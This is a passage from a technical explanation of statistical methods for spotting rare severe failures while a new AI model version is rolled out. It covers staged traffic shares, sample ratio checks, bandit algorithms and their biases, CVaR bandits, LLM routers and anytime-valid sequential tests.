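Delay also weakens clean results, because the latest exposures may include failures that nobody has reported yet. In the staged rollout above, a two-day delay means that only the first day's 10,000 exposures count when the 1% stage ends, so the bound is about 1 in 3,300 instead of 1 in 10,000. The bound is 1 in 27,000 at the end of the 5% stage and 1 in 144,000 at the end of the 25% stage.

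### A small constant share or a short, large test

Sending the candidate a small, constant share of traffic limits the failures that occur before anyone can react. It also keeps the candidate in use long enough to receive requests that a one-day test would miss, such as those people send only at weekends. Unlike a falling exploration rate, a constant share never stops producing evidence.

Constant exploration helps detect rare failures because it keeps sending traffic to every option, even those that a few trials might have ruled out. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) criticises epsilon-greedy for this. The usual objection is that it wastes reward, but the loss is small. If the candidate's everyday answers are worse by 0.01, giving it 1% of a million daily requests adds 100 units of average loss a day, the same as two severe failures with a loss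 of 50 each. It is also unclear whether exploration rates that fall over time do better in practice. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* mentions a 2005 study by Vermorel and Mohri that found no practical advantage in them, and uses constant rates in its own experiments for that reason.

*SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018), a paper about experiments at LinkedIn, argues for short, large tests. The company ran more than 5,000 experiments a year, and each took an average of four steps of about six days each to reach all users. The paper argues that this slowness did not make the experiments safer. For example, if a change reduces revenue by 1%, testing it on 10% of users for two weeks would lose more revenue than testing it on 50% for two days, and only the shorter test would detect the loss.

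That example does not apply directly to rare failures. The 10% test fails because running longer than a week adds little precision for LinkedIn's measures. If failures are independent, each additional exposure is as informative as the last, so a small test eventually produces an answer. In the running example, it also produces fewer candidate failures, about 25 at a 1% share compared with 37 at an even split. The argument against a small test is stronger when failures cluster by user, because new users then provide more information than further requests from the same ones.

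A better reason for speed is that the candidate may be the safer version, and a cautious schedule protects users only if the candidate is more dangerous. Suppose the rates are reversed, so that the incumbent fails on 1 request in 10,000 and the candidate on 1 in 20,000. By the two-rate formula, showing this difference takes 12.6 days if the candidate gets 1% of traffic, and in that time the incumbent causes about 620 failures that the candidate would have avoided. At an even split, the test takes less than a day and the incumbent causes about 19 such failures.

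Xu and colleagues recommend starting an experiment small, moving to 50% as soon as the risk looks low, and staying there for at least a week, because a one-day result mostly reflects heavy users. This plan also seems sensible for severe failures, except that the small stage should last until the candidate has enough clean exposures and the reporting delay for them has passed. LinkedIn's teams could judge a risk low partly from prior knowledge, for example when an experiment only changed the colour of some text, but people can rarely be that confident about a new version of an AI model.

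### Checking that the planned split happened

All these calculations use planned shares, but the software does not always split traffic as planned. A *sample ratio mismatch* is a difference between the planned and observed split that is too large to be chance. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how eBay checks for it. In the paper's example, an experiment meant to divide users equally ends with 2,108 in one group and 3,183 in the other. That gap is nearly 15 standard errors, too large to be chance.

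For a candidate with a planned share q of n requests, the expected count is qn and the standard deviation is √(nq(1 − q)). A candidate with a 1% share of a million daily requests should get within about 200 of 10,000 requests on 95% of days. A count of 9,000 would be ten standard deviations too low.

On a busy service, however, this check flags deviations too small to matter. eBay therefore tests whether the split is off by more than a set tolerance. For small shares the tolerance is 5% of the share, so a planned 1% could vary between 0.95% and 1.05%. Because eBay repeats the check every hour or day, it uses a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checks as data accumulates. Nie and colleagues compared this with a standard chi-square test on 519 long-running experiments. With the chi-square test, 28% of alarms were correct, compared with 95% for eBay's test, though both caught only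 about 48% of the labelled mismatches. They attribute many of the misses to labels that were unreliable in small samples.

At eBay, uneven group sizes had causes that could also arise when a service switches between AI models. One team sent the test group to a new service through an extra redirection. The assignment was even, but some requests failed or timed out on the way, so the new service received too few. In another experiment, the new version slowed the site down in one country. Automated visitors there then made fewer requests per minute, so they got past the filter meant to remove them and inflated that country's test group by about 11%.

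Both cases show why an operator should compare counts at several points. eBay checks how many users are assigned to each group and how many reach the feature. The operator of an AI service could likewise count the requests assigned to the candidate, the answers it produced and the answers the grader examined. The zero-failure bound should use only the number of answers examined.

The logs can contain serious errors even when the traffic ratio is correct. For example, if the system passes a request to the incumbent whenever the candidate is slow, but logs the answer as the candidate's, the counts match the plan even though some of the recorded exposures to the candidate never happened. Each log entry should therefore record which version actually produced the answer.

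Lost records are harder to notice. If every severe failure also crashed the process that writes the log, the candidate would lose about one record in 10,000. At a 1% share, its daily count would fall by one, well within eBay's tolerance of 500, and the log would contain no severe failures. To catch this, the operator has to match each request assigned to the candidate with a graded answer and investigate every request that has none.

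## Bandit algorithms that shift traffic towards the better-scoring version

A bandit algorithm adjusts each version's share of traffic as results arrive, so the operator has no planned split to check, and the number of requests the candidate handles depends on how well it scores. If the score measures everyday quality, a version can lose nearly all its traffic before anyone has seen enough of its answers to judge how often it fails severely.

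Suppose users approve or disapprove of each answer, so every request earns a reward of 1 or 0. The incumbent wins approval 62% of the time and the candidate 60%. Each request sent to the candidate then costs 0.02 approvals on average. Regret is the sum of these costs. If g is the gap between the two averages and N(T) is the number of the first T requests that went to the lower-scoring version,

regret = g × N(T).

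With more than two versions, each lower-scoring version adds to the regret its gap in average score from the best version, multiplied by its number of exposures. An algorithm can't change these gaps, so it can reduce regret only by giving the lower-scoring versions fewer exposures.

### Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling

How quickly an algorithm can safely abandon a version depends on how much each answer reveals about its approval rate. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL, measures this. For a version with true approval rate a, compared with a possible rate b,

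KL(a, b) = a × ln(a/b) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

KL is the average evidence per answer for a over b, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. After N answers, the data are typically about e^(N × KL) times as likely under a as under b. KL is 0.00084 when a is 0.60 and b is 0.62, and 0.0204 when a is 0.50 and b is 0.60, so each answer is about 24 times as informative in the second case.

An *upper-confidence-bound* algorithm, or UCB, scores each version by the highest approval rate that its results still make plausible. Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study a form called KL-UCB. It first sends one request to each version. Before every later request, it finds for each version the highest rate z that satisfies

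N × KL(measured average, z) ≤ ln(1 + t × (ln t)²),

where N is the version's exposures so far and t is the total number of requests. It sends the next request to the version with the highest z, records the result and repeats the calculation. A version can have a high z because its average is high or because it has handled few requests.

Suppose that after a million requests, the incumbent has averaged 0.60 over 999,000 and the candidate 0.50 over 1,000. Their upper bounds are 0.603 and 0.597, so the incumbent gets the next request. The candidate's bound rises slowly as t grows. If the averages stay the same, the candidate will not get another request until about request 5.4 million.

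Thompson sampling turns each version's count of approvals and disapprovals into a probability distribution over its approval rate, usually a beta distribution. For each request, it draws one rate at random from each distribution, sends the request to the version with the highest draw, and updates that version's distribution with the result.

The chance of a lucky draw falls quickly as exposures increase. Suppose the incumbent's approval rate is known to be 0.60 and the candidate has received approval on exactly half its requests. The candidate's chance of getting the next request is about 2% after 100 exposures, 1 in 40,000 after 400, and less than 1 in a billion after 900.

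### The Lai-Robbins limit

An algorithm that never returned to a low-scoring version would sometimes abandon the better version for good. Lai and Robbins worked out in 1985 how much checking is unavoidable. Their result covers any algorithm that keeps regret low whatever the true rates are. If the lower-scoring version has rate a and the other has rate b, then over a large number of requests T, it must receive on average at least about

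N(T) = ln T / KL(a, b)

exposures. The formula has a simple explanation. After N exposures, the chance that a better version has produced results this poor is about e^(−N × KL). A wrong decision could cost an amount proportional to T, so the algorithm has to reduce that chance to about 1/T, which requires N × KL to reach ln T.

KL-UCB and Thompson sampling both approach this limit as T grows. Fan and Glynn call such algorithms *optimized*, because no algorithm that works across all rates can have lower average regret in the long run. The table applies the formula to 100 million requests, or 100 days at a million a day.

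| Approval rates | Exposures of the lower-scoring version | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 against 0.62 | 21,800 | 89% |
| 0.50 against 0.60 | 900 | 9% |

Waiting longer hardly helps, because another 100 million requests would add only about 820 exposures in the first case and 34 in the second. The formula describes long-run behaviour, so the exact totals vary by algorithm. The extra term in KL-UCB's bound raises both totals by roughly a third, to about 1,200 in the second case.

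The choice of score causes this shortage. If the reward were 0 for a severe failure and 1 for anything else, KL for the running example would be only about 0.00002. An optimized algorithm would then send the candidate about 950,000 of the 100 million requests, and these would include about 95 failures.

### When the shortage matters

If the candidate is less safe and scores worse, the bandit sends it less traffic. This protects users, as long as nobody later adopts the candidate because it has no recorded failures.

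The outcome is different when the less safe version scores better. Suppose the candidate's approval rate is 0.62 and the incumbent's is 0.60. The candidate's first severe failure will probably occur within a couple of hours, but the algorithm will still send it nearly all later requests. Over 100 million requests, the candidate causes about 10,000 severe failures, twice as many as the incumbent would have caused. The algorithm does not correct this, because severe failures lower the candidate's average approval by at most 0.0001, even if every one earns disapproval. Somebody has to count severe failures separately and be able to overrule the algorithm.

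In this case the operator also lacks a reliable baseline, because the incumbent handles only about 21,800 requests, with one failure expected. With a split this uneven, the exact test needs roughly 200,000 requests to the incumbent for 80% power to detect that the candidate fails twice as often. Records from before the trial can help, but only if the mix of requests and the grader have not changed.

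A third problem is that the better version may score poorly early on by chance. The algorithm then sends it less traffic, leaving little new data to correct the early estimate, and the operator may reject it without a fair test.

### Early bad luck and the tail of regret

Fan and Glynn show that this kind of bad luck is the usual cause of very high regret. For optimized algorithms and many kinds of continuous score, the probability that regret exceeds a large value x falls only in proportion to 1/x, apart from slower-changing factors, so regret ten times as large is only about ten times less likely.

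The regret distribution has a lighter tail when scores can only be 0 or 1. By the paper's formula, a regret ten times as large is about 11 times less likely when the two versions' approval rates are 0.60 and 0.62, and about 21 times less likely when they are 0.50 and 0.60.

A short run of bad results can shut out a good version for a long time. Suppose a version with a true approval rate of 0.60 competes with one at 0.50, and its first 20 answers all earn disapproval. KL-UCB will not use it again until about request 22,000. If its first 30 answers all earn disapproval, KL-UCB will not use it again until nearly request 5 million. The number of bad results needed grows only with the logarithm of the wait. A worse version would need an enormous number of lucky results to keep its average falsely high for as long, because it would be handling most of the traffic.

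These runs are extremely unlikely, with 20 disapprovals in a row having a chance of about 1 in 90 million. The result is more worrying when successive scores are related, as they may be for requests from the same conversation. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best version averages 0.8 and the next best 0.7. When scores are independent, a tenfold larger regret is about 22 times less likely. If the best version's chance of a good score is instead 0.875 after a good score and 0.5 after a bad one, a tenfold larger regret is only about 4 times less likely, and average regret grows as a power of T instead of its logarithm.

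Extra exploration makes these large losses rarer. If KL-UCB explores 1 + b times as much, average regret rises by the same factor, and the probability of a regret above x falls at least as fast as 1/x^(1 + b), again apart from slower-changing factors. Doubling exploration is an efficient way to avoid abandoning the better-scoring version, but it helps much less with detecting rare failures. At approval rates of 0.50 and 0.60, it raises the lower-scoring version's exposures from 900 to 1,800 and the chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure from 9% to 17%. A 95% chance would require about 33 times the usual exploration.

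Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to a much wider range of scores. They prove that, for a generalized KL-UCB algorithm, the probability of regret above x falls at least about as fast as 1/x. When scores can take only a known, finite set of values, such as one to five stars, they find the exact rate of decline. When scores can take any value in a fixed range, their upper and lower bounds on this rate do not always match. They leave Thompson sampling to future work.

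Regret in these results is the everyday approval lost over a whole experiment, so its tail consists of unlucky experiments, while the tail of loss consists of the worst individual requests. An experiment can have almost no regret and still produce thousands of severe failures if the version with the best approval rate is also the less safe one. Fan and Glynn's remedy makes unlucky experiments rarer, but it does not make any version safer.

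### Identifying the best version at a set confidence

An operator may care less about approvals lost during a trial than about choosing correctly at the end. *Best-arm identification* algorithms are designed for this goal (an arm is one of the options). They must identify the version with the best average in as few requests as possible, with at most a chosen probability δ of being wrong. Since they do not have to minimise regret, they can keep sending a large share of traffic to the version that looks worse.

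*Best Arm Identification in Rare Events* (Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja, 2023) applies this to options that nearly always give no reward and occasionally give a large one. Its main example is online advertising, where perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks and only a few of those who click buy. In the paper's model, a small number γ and an index α describe how rare an option's rewards are. The size of a reward is proportional to γ^(−α) and its probability to γ^α. With γ at 0.01 and α at 2, for example, an option might give a reward of 10,000 once in 10,000 trials. The larger size offsets the lower probability, so options whose rewards differ in rarity can have similar averages.

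When rewards are this rare, the number of times a particular reward appears in a large sample is close to a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events. For a reward with probability p, compared with a possible probability p′, KL is then approximately

p × ln(p/p′) + p′ − p,

added up over the possible reward sizes. This approximation makes the calculations much faster.

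Those calculations involve a known lower bound on sample size. Any algorithm that meets the chosen confidence must use, on average, at least

ln(1/(2.4δ)) / V

requests, where V is the evidence per request under the best possible split of traffic. For the running example, counting only severe failures and taking δ as 5%, the best split sends about 53% of traffic to the incumbent. The bound is about 498,000 requests.

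A *track-and-stop* algorithm is designed to approach this bound. It works in batches and guarantees each version about √t of the first t requests. After every batch, it estimates the best split from the results so far, then sends requests in roughly those proportions. It stops once the evidence for the leading version passes a threshold.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared their approximate algorithm with an exact one in four simulated problems, each with three or five options, at 99% confidence. The algorithms used between 0.9 million and 17 million samples, with the approximate one needing about 1% to 13% more than the exact one. The researchers describe its computation as 6 to 12 times faster, though their running times for one problem give a ratio of nearly 15.

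The improvement reduces computing time but not the number of failures an operator must see, and the number of samples still grows in inverse proportion to the rarest option's reward probability. The stopping threshold is also very conservative at practical sample sizes. In the running example, reaching it at 95% confidence would take about 21 million requests, more than forty times the lower bound.

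The method can be adapted to severe failures by looking for the lowest average loss instead of the highest average reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention factory shutdowns and computer outages as possible uses. In their model, every request without a rare event has a value of zero, so the method suits a loss that counts only severe failures. If the loss also includes ordinary answer quality, small differences in that quality can determine which version has the lower average.

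The algorithm also needs an upper limit on the size of a single reward or loss. Without one, a version with a good record could still cause a loss that is too rare to have been seen but large enough to change the ranking. The higher the limit, the more requests the algorithm may need to rule out such losses. An operator could reasonably set a maximum loss for a deleted file, but one for advice that leads to a death would be hard to justify.

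### Why averages from a bandit are biased

After a trial with a bandit algorithm, the average of a version's results often underestimates its true approval rate. Suppose the true rate is 50%, and the algorithm sends the version one request, then a second only if the first response is approved. The measured approval rate will be 0% half the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, which gives a mean of 37.5%.

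*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains why bandit algorithms generally underestimate a version's average score. A version that scores too low by chance at the start gets few further requests, so its average stays low, while one that scores too high gets more requests and its average falls back towards the true value.

*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that a version's average can also be biased upward, either by stopping when the version looks good or by reporting whichever version looks best. When an algorithm both shifts traffic and picks a winner, the combined bias can go in either direction.

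A measured severe-failure rate is biased only if failures affect how much data the operator collects. If traffic depends on approval, and approval is unrelated to severe failures, the rate is unbiased. But if the operator ends the trial at the candidate's first failure and divides one by the number of exposures so far, the estimate will be too high on average. When the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the estimate will average about nine times the true rate.

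For bias from traffic shifts, statisticians use *inverse propensity weighting*, which divides each result by the probability that the request would go to that version. If e_t is the candidate's probability of receiving request t, the estimated failure rate is

(1/T) × the sum of 1/e_t over the candidate's failures.

In the two-request example, suppose the algorithm has a 90% chance of making the second request after approval and a 10% chance after disapproval. A result that had a 10% chance of being collected counts ten times, to make up for the nine similar results that the algorithm did not collect. The weighted estimate then averages exactly 0.5.

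Weighting the results only works if every version always has some chance of being used. Ordinary UCB makes no random choices, so a version's probability of being used is either 0 or 1, and weighting cannot recover the missing results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists positive assignment probabilities among the conditions for an estimator that adjusts the weights to keep its variance stable.

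*Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) also gives an augmented form of the weighted estimate, which adds a prediction of what each version would have done on the requests it did not receive. Good predictions can reduce the variance for common outcomes. They help little with a 1-in-10,000 failure unless the predictor can tell which requests are more likely to cause it, because predicting almost no chance of failure for every request adds almost no information.

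### What a minimum share restores

Weighting removes the bias but increases the variance. A failure counts as two if it occurs while the candidate's share is 50%, and as a thousand if the share is 0.1%, so a single late failure could dominate the estimate.

A minimum share prevents this. If the candidate's probability of receiving a request never falls below e_min, the variance of its estimated failure rate is at most about

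p / (T × e_min),

the same as with a fixed share of e_min. A bandit algorithm can raise the candidate's share above the minimum, but it cannot make the estimate less precise than this.

The minimum also restores a lower bound on the chance of seeing at least one failure. Whatever has happened so far, the next request has at least an e_min × p chance of producing a failure from the candidate, so the chance of seeing none in T requests is at most (1 − e_min × p)^T. With a 1% minimum and a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, three million requests give at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, as they would with a fixed 1% share.

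The operator can choose the candidate's minimum share of traffic based on the length of the trial. Over 100 million requests, a minimum of 0.03% provides 30,000 candidate exposures, enough to see a first failure. A minimum of 0.25% provides about the 250,000 needed for a comparison with the incumbent. If the candidate's approval rate is lower by 0.10, the operator would lose 3,000 approvals with the smaller minimum and 25,000 with the larger, compared with about 90 under an optimized algorithm. Most operators could accept either loss, since the trial would produce roughly 60 million approvals in total.

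*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) derives such a minimum probability for experiments with several options. The required probability falls as the trial gets longer and rises with the inverse square of the difference to be detected. *Power Constrained Bandits* (2020) describes how to add probability limits to many existing algorithms without losing their regret guarantees, but those guarantees measure regret against an ideal rule that obeys the same limits. If regret is instead measured against always using the better-scoring version, a constant minimum makes it grow in proportion to T.

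*Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) proves that, in experiments where one person's treatment can affect others, more accurate estimates of the difference between options require more regret. For the error to shrink as fast as 1/√T, regret must grow in proportion to T.

Experiments without a safety purpose have the same difficulty. *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (2022) finds that standard bandit algorithms discard options too quickly for experimenters to learn accurately from the data afterwards. According to *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery* (2026), Thompson sampling needs many more samples than an equal split to reach the same statistical power. That paper offers a tool for choosing how much reward to give up for a shorter trial. It also corrects hypothesis tests by simulating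 how the same algorithm would behave if there were no difference between the options.

Keeping a minimum share of traffic on each version also preserves statistical power for unplanned analyses, according to *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2025). This matters for AI services because developers sometimes recognise a kind of harm only after a trial, as OpenAI did with sycophancy. If both versions handled requests throughout the trial, developers can regrade the stored answers under a new criterion, whereas a version that received only 900 requests would leave few answers to grade.

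### Bandits that optimise CVaR

Several bandit algorithms change the score and seek the version with the best CVaR, the average over its worst results, instead of the best overall average. Baudry, Gautron and colleagues (2020) adapted Thompson sampling for this purpose in *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits*. Their method applies to scores with known limits, and they prove that it matches the lower bound on regret measured by CVaR, which no earlier method had done.

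In the running example, a lower bound of this type is much better for detection than the one for approval. Suppose each failure has a loss of 50, the largest allowed, and CVaR is computed over the worst 0.1% of requests. The candidate's CVaR is then nearly twice the incumbent's, almost entirely because the candidate fails twice as often. An algorithm that reached the bound would have to distinguish the two failure rates, so it would send the candidate roughly 950,000 of 100 million requests, as it would if only severe failures were scored.

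The sample requirement has not gone away, though. *Risk-Averse Stochastic Convex Bandit* (2018) proves that, for losses between 0 and 1, the error in a CVaR estimate from N samples is at most of order

√(ln(N/δ) / (α²N)),

where α is the fraction of worst requests and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Apart from the logarithm, keeping the same error bound takes 2,500 times as many samples for the worst 0.1% as for the worst 5%. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the running example needs far fewer. There, comparing the two CVaRs is almost the same as comparing failure counts, which takes about 371,000 exposures per version with an even split.

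Assumptions about the distribution can make CVaR look much easier to estimate than it is. *Risk-Constrained Thompson Sampling for CVaR Bandits* (2020) assumes that rewards follow a normal distribution, so the mean and standard deviation determine the whole tail. Suppose that, before any failure has appeared, an operator fits a normal distribution to the candidate's losses, with a mean of 0.19 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The estimated CVaR for the worst 0.1% is about 1.2, but the true value is above 5.

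Dropping all assumptions about the loss distributions does not work either. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* (2020) studies how to find the option with the lowest conditional value at risk (CVaR) at a set confidence level, and shows why the possible distributions need some restriction. Moving a tiny amount of probability to an enormous loss can raise CVaR by any amount while hardly changing what an operator would expect to observe, so no sample size can rule it out.

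A bandit algorithm can also optimize the average score while limiting each version's CVaR, as in *Constrained regret minimization for multi-criterion multi-armed bandits* (2020). However, it still needs enough exposures to tell whether a version exceeds the limit.

### Routers for language models

Some services permanently use bandit algorithms to choose a language model for each request. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) covers several kinds of bandit, including one that combines Thompson sampling with forced exploration.

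*Learning to Route and Schedule LLMs from User Retrials* (Bae, Son and Lee, 2026) describes such an algorithm. For each new query, the router explores with a probability proportional to 1/√t, where t is the round number, and takes the models in turn. Otherwise it uses Thompson sampling. With two models, one model per query and a proportionality constant of 1, forced exploration sends at most about 10,000 queries to each model in 100 million rounds. That many queries would give a 63% chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure at least once, compared with 9% for the 900 exposures in the earlier example.

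The router learns from whether users ask again, which Bae and colleagues treat as a sign of dissatisfaction. This avoids interrupting people for ratings, but a user who gets harmful advice and likes it has no reason to ask again, so the router would count that failure as a success.

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) gives each new model a short period of forced exploration, then uses a form of UCB that also accounts for cost. In tests on 1,824 benchmark prompts, where another language model graded quality, the router integrated a new model within about 142 requests. Even if the new model had handled all of those requests, the chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 failure would have been only 1.4%.

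ParetoBandit also raises the uncertainty bonus in a model's score the longer the model goes unused, up to about 14 times the normal size, so that the router tries it again. This helps detect when a supplier has made a model better or worse.

To adapt quickly, however, the router gradually reduces the weight of old results. With one setting that Taberner-Miller discusses, a result keeps about 37% of its weight after 333 requests and 5% after 1,000. That may be sensible for tracking everyday quality, but a severe failure would have almost no influence after a few thousand more requests. The operator would again need a separate record of severe failures and exposures.

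*Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) encourages exploration in another way, by training the router with a bonus for varied choices. The bonus makes the router less likely to settle on one model too soon, but it does not set a minimum share of traffic for any model. An operator who wants a sample-size guarantee would have to add a minimum share, for example by sending 1% of requests to models chosen at random and recording the probability of each choice.

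## Testing continuously while traffic is being split

An operator who records severe failures will want to check the record every day, because each day's delay may let a less safe candidate harm more users. But the earlier test for comparing two failure rates is valid only if the operator checks once, at the planned end.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

Suppose two versions are equally safe, and the operator runs an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm risk every day, stopping as soon as a result is significant. Each check is another chance to be misled. If ten checks used separate data, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Each check actually reuses the earlier data, which makes the true figure lower but still far above 5%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these figures for equally spaced checks:

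| Number of checks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited checks, a false alarm is certain. Pocock proposes a stricter threshold for each check, such as 1.58% for five checks or about 1% for ten. He applies this method to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last analysis, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The difference met the usual 5% standard but not the stricter one, so he calls it interesting but inconclusive.

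This method requires investigators to fix the number of checks in advance. That suits a committee that meets twice a year, but an operator may look at a dashboard hundreds of times. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, simulated 100 experiments in which the two versions were identical. They ran two ordinary tests after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. One test gave a false alarm in 64 experiments and the other in 57.

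### The likelihood ratio and Ville's inequality

An *anytime-valid test* keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often people look at the data and whatever their reason for stopping. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) proposed p-values with this property for A/B tests. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes Adobe's release of a testing service based on similar methods.

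The simplest anytime-valid test tracks a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the data so far if the suspected problem exists, divided by their probability if it does not. The ratio starts at 1, and each new result multiplies it by some factor.

If the problem does not exist, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game, where each round leaves his money unchanged on average. Suppose he stops if he reaches $20. His chance of getting there is at most 1 in 20, because with a higher chance he would finish with more than $1 on average, which a fair game does not allow.

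By *Ville's inequality* (1939), if the ratio starts at 1 and there is no problem, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Stopping when the ratio reaches 20 therefore keeps the false-alarm risk to at most 5% for the whole trial, and stopping at 100 keeps it to at most 1%.

Statisticians call this kind of running measure an *e-process*. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon, 2026) shows how to derive a *confidence sequence* from one. This is a range, updated as data arrive, that has at least a 95% chance of containing the true value throughout the experiment. An ordinary confidence interval gives that guarantee only at one sample size chosen beforehand.

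### Counting which version failed

Like the exact test that Microsoft used on Azure, Lindon and Malek's sequential test looks only at which version each failure comes from. The chance that it is the candidate is q, its share of traffic at that moment, if the rates are equal, and rq/(rq + 1 − q) if the candidate's rate is r times the incumbent's. Dividing the probabilities under the two hypotheses gives the factors for the likelihood ratio:

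- a candidate failure multiplies it by r/(rq + 1 − q);
- an incumbent failure multiplies it by 1/(rq + 1 − q).

Requests without a failure leave the ratio unchanged. For a suspected doubling under an even split, each candidate failure multiplies the ratio by 4/3 and each incumbent failure multiplies it by 2/3. Eleven candidate failures in a row raise the ratio to 23.7, past the threshold of 20. A more typical mix of 36 candidate failures and 18 incumbent failures raises it to about 21.

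The average time to an alarm follows from the logarithm of the ratio. If the candidate's rate has truly doubled, two thirds of failures come from the candidate, so each failure adds on average

(2/3) × ln(4/3) + (1/3) × ln(2/3) = 0.0566.

The threshold is ln 20, or about 3.0, so the test needs about 53 failures on average. The true average is slightly higher because the last failure usually pushes the ratio past 20. In the running example, 53 failures take about 700,000 requests.

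The fixed-sample comparison needs about the same amount of traffic for 80% power. The sequential test will eventually detect a real doubling if the operator lets it run. Roughly half of tests end within 43 failures, but about one in eight needs more than 100. Because the sequential test lets the operator check the results at any time, it has less power at a given sample size. After 56 failures, it has raised an alarm in roughly 65% of cases, compared with 79% for the fixed-sample test.

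When the candidate gets 1% of traffic, each candidate failure multiplies the ratio by 1.98 and each incumbent failure multiplies it by 0.99. Five candidate failures in a row are enough for an alarm, because each would be very surprising if the versions were equally safe. Such a run is unlikely even if the candidate's failure rate has doubled, and the alarm then takes an average of nearly 800 failures, about 16 of them from the candidate, and at least 16 days at a million requests a day.

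The operator must choose r before seeing the data, and a test designed for a doubling reacts slowly to a much worse candidate. To address this, the operator can average the ratios for several values of r, since an average of fair games is also fair. If the operator averages the ratios for a doubling and a tenfold increase, two candidate failures in a row at a 1% share raise the average to 44. However, detecting a doubling under an even split then takes about 65 failures instead of 53.

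Lindon and Malek average over every possible split of the failures between the two versions. If every split gets equal weight and traffic is divided evenly, eight failures in a row from the candidate raise an alarm, but if the candidate produces two thirds of the failures, the alarm takes about 90 failures. Lindon and Malek therefore suggest putting more weight on small differences when the experimenter expects them.

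### Changing the share during the test

If the failure rates are equal, the average factor is

q × r/(rq + 1 − q) + (1 − q) × 1/(rq + 1 − q) = 1

for any share q. The game stays fair when the share changes, so the test remains valid during a staged rollout or under a bandit algorithm. The operator can even change the share in response to earlier failures. However, the system must set each share before the request arrives, and then assign the request at random with that probability. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-processes for a similar reason, since its auditors can choose their next test after seeing earlier results.

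For each failure, the test must use the candidate's share of traffic when the request arrived. Suppose an operator raises that share from 1% to 5% but forgets to update the formula. Each failure then increases the ratio by about 4% on average, even if the versions are equally safe. At 50 failures a day, the test would typically give a false alarm within three days.

As in Wald's example of the two guns, changes over time that affect both versions alike do not invalidate the test, because the candidate's expected share of the failures stays the same. Lindon and Malek found such variation in an experiment on two sign-up pages at a streaming company. The data were inconsistent with a constant success rate for each page, but consistent with a constant ratio between the two rates. A test that assumed only the constant ratio could identify the better page after about one week instead of nine.

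### What breaks the guarantee

The test is unreliable if the versions serve different kinds of users. Suppose paying customers make up half the traffic and all get the candidate, and their requests cause failures twice as often with either version. The test will wrongly indicate that the candidate is worse, usually after about 50 failures. The two groups of users can also become different during a trial that began with random assignment. If the candidate is slow and impatient users leave, those who remain may send different requests from the incumbent's users.

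Missing records can cause the opposite error. If the candidate fails twice as often but the log loses half of the candidate's failures, the recorded failures split equally between the two versions and the ratio tends to fall towards zero. Checking the data more often would not reveal this fault. Lindon and Malek mention an experiment in which data processing accidentally removed some users of the new version, with a probability that depended on their results.

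Repeated failures from one conversation also make the game unfair. If every failure appeared twice in an evenly split test, the factors would effectively be 16/9 and 4/9, which average more than 1. An operator who assigns whole conversations to versions can avoid this by counting at most one failure from each conversation.

### Netflix's canary tests

Netflix uses sequential tests when it tries new software on a small group of users. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian describe tests that compare the full distribution of a measurement instead of just its average, such as the delay between pressing play and the start of a film. The null hypothesis for this delay was that, for any cutoff, delays longer than the cutoff are no more common in the new version than in the old one. If developers do not know which direction of change would be bad, they can test for any difference.

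The method draws a confidence band around each version's distribution. The bands narrow as data arrive, but they are wide enough to cover the true distributions at every sample size at once. Netflix rejects the new version when the two bands separate anywhere in the harmful direction. A test that can only reject might run forever on good software, so Netflix also ends the test when the bands show that any increase is smaller than a tolerance chosen by the developer.

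In one canary test, the method detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. The median had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped playback on several kinds of device, and the test detected the drop in successful starts after 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's existing tests would have taken at least 30 minutes.

For the second case, they compared the times between successive events in each group. This comparison assumes the gaps are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same during the test. They consider the assumption reasonable when events arrive quickly and the test is short, but likely to fail for slow events because usage varies over the day. For slow events, they suggest a test based on the proportion of events from each version.

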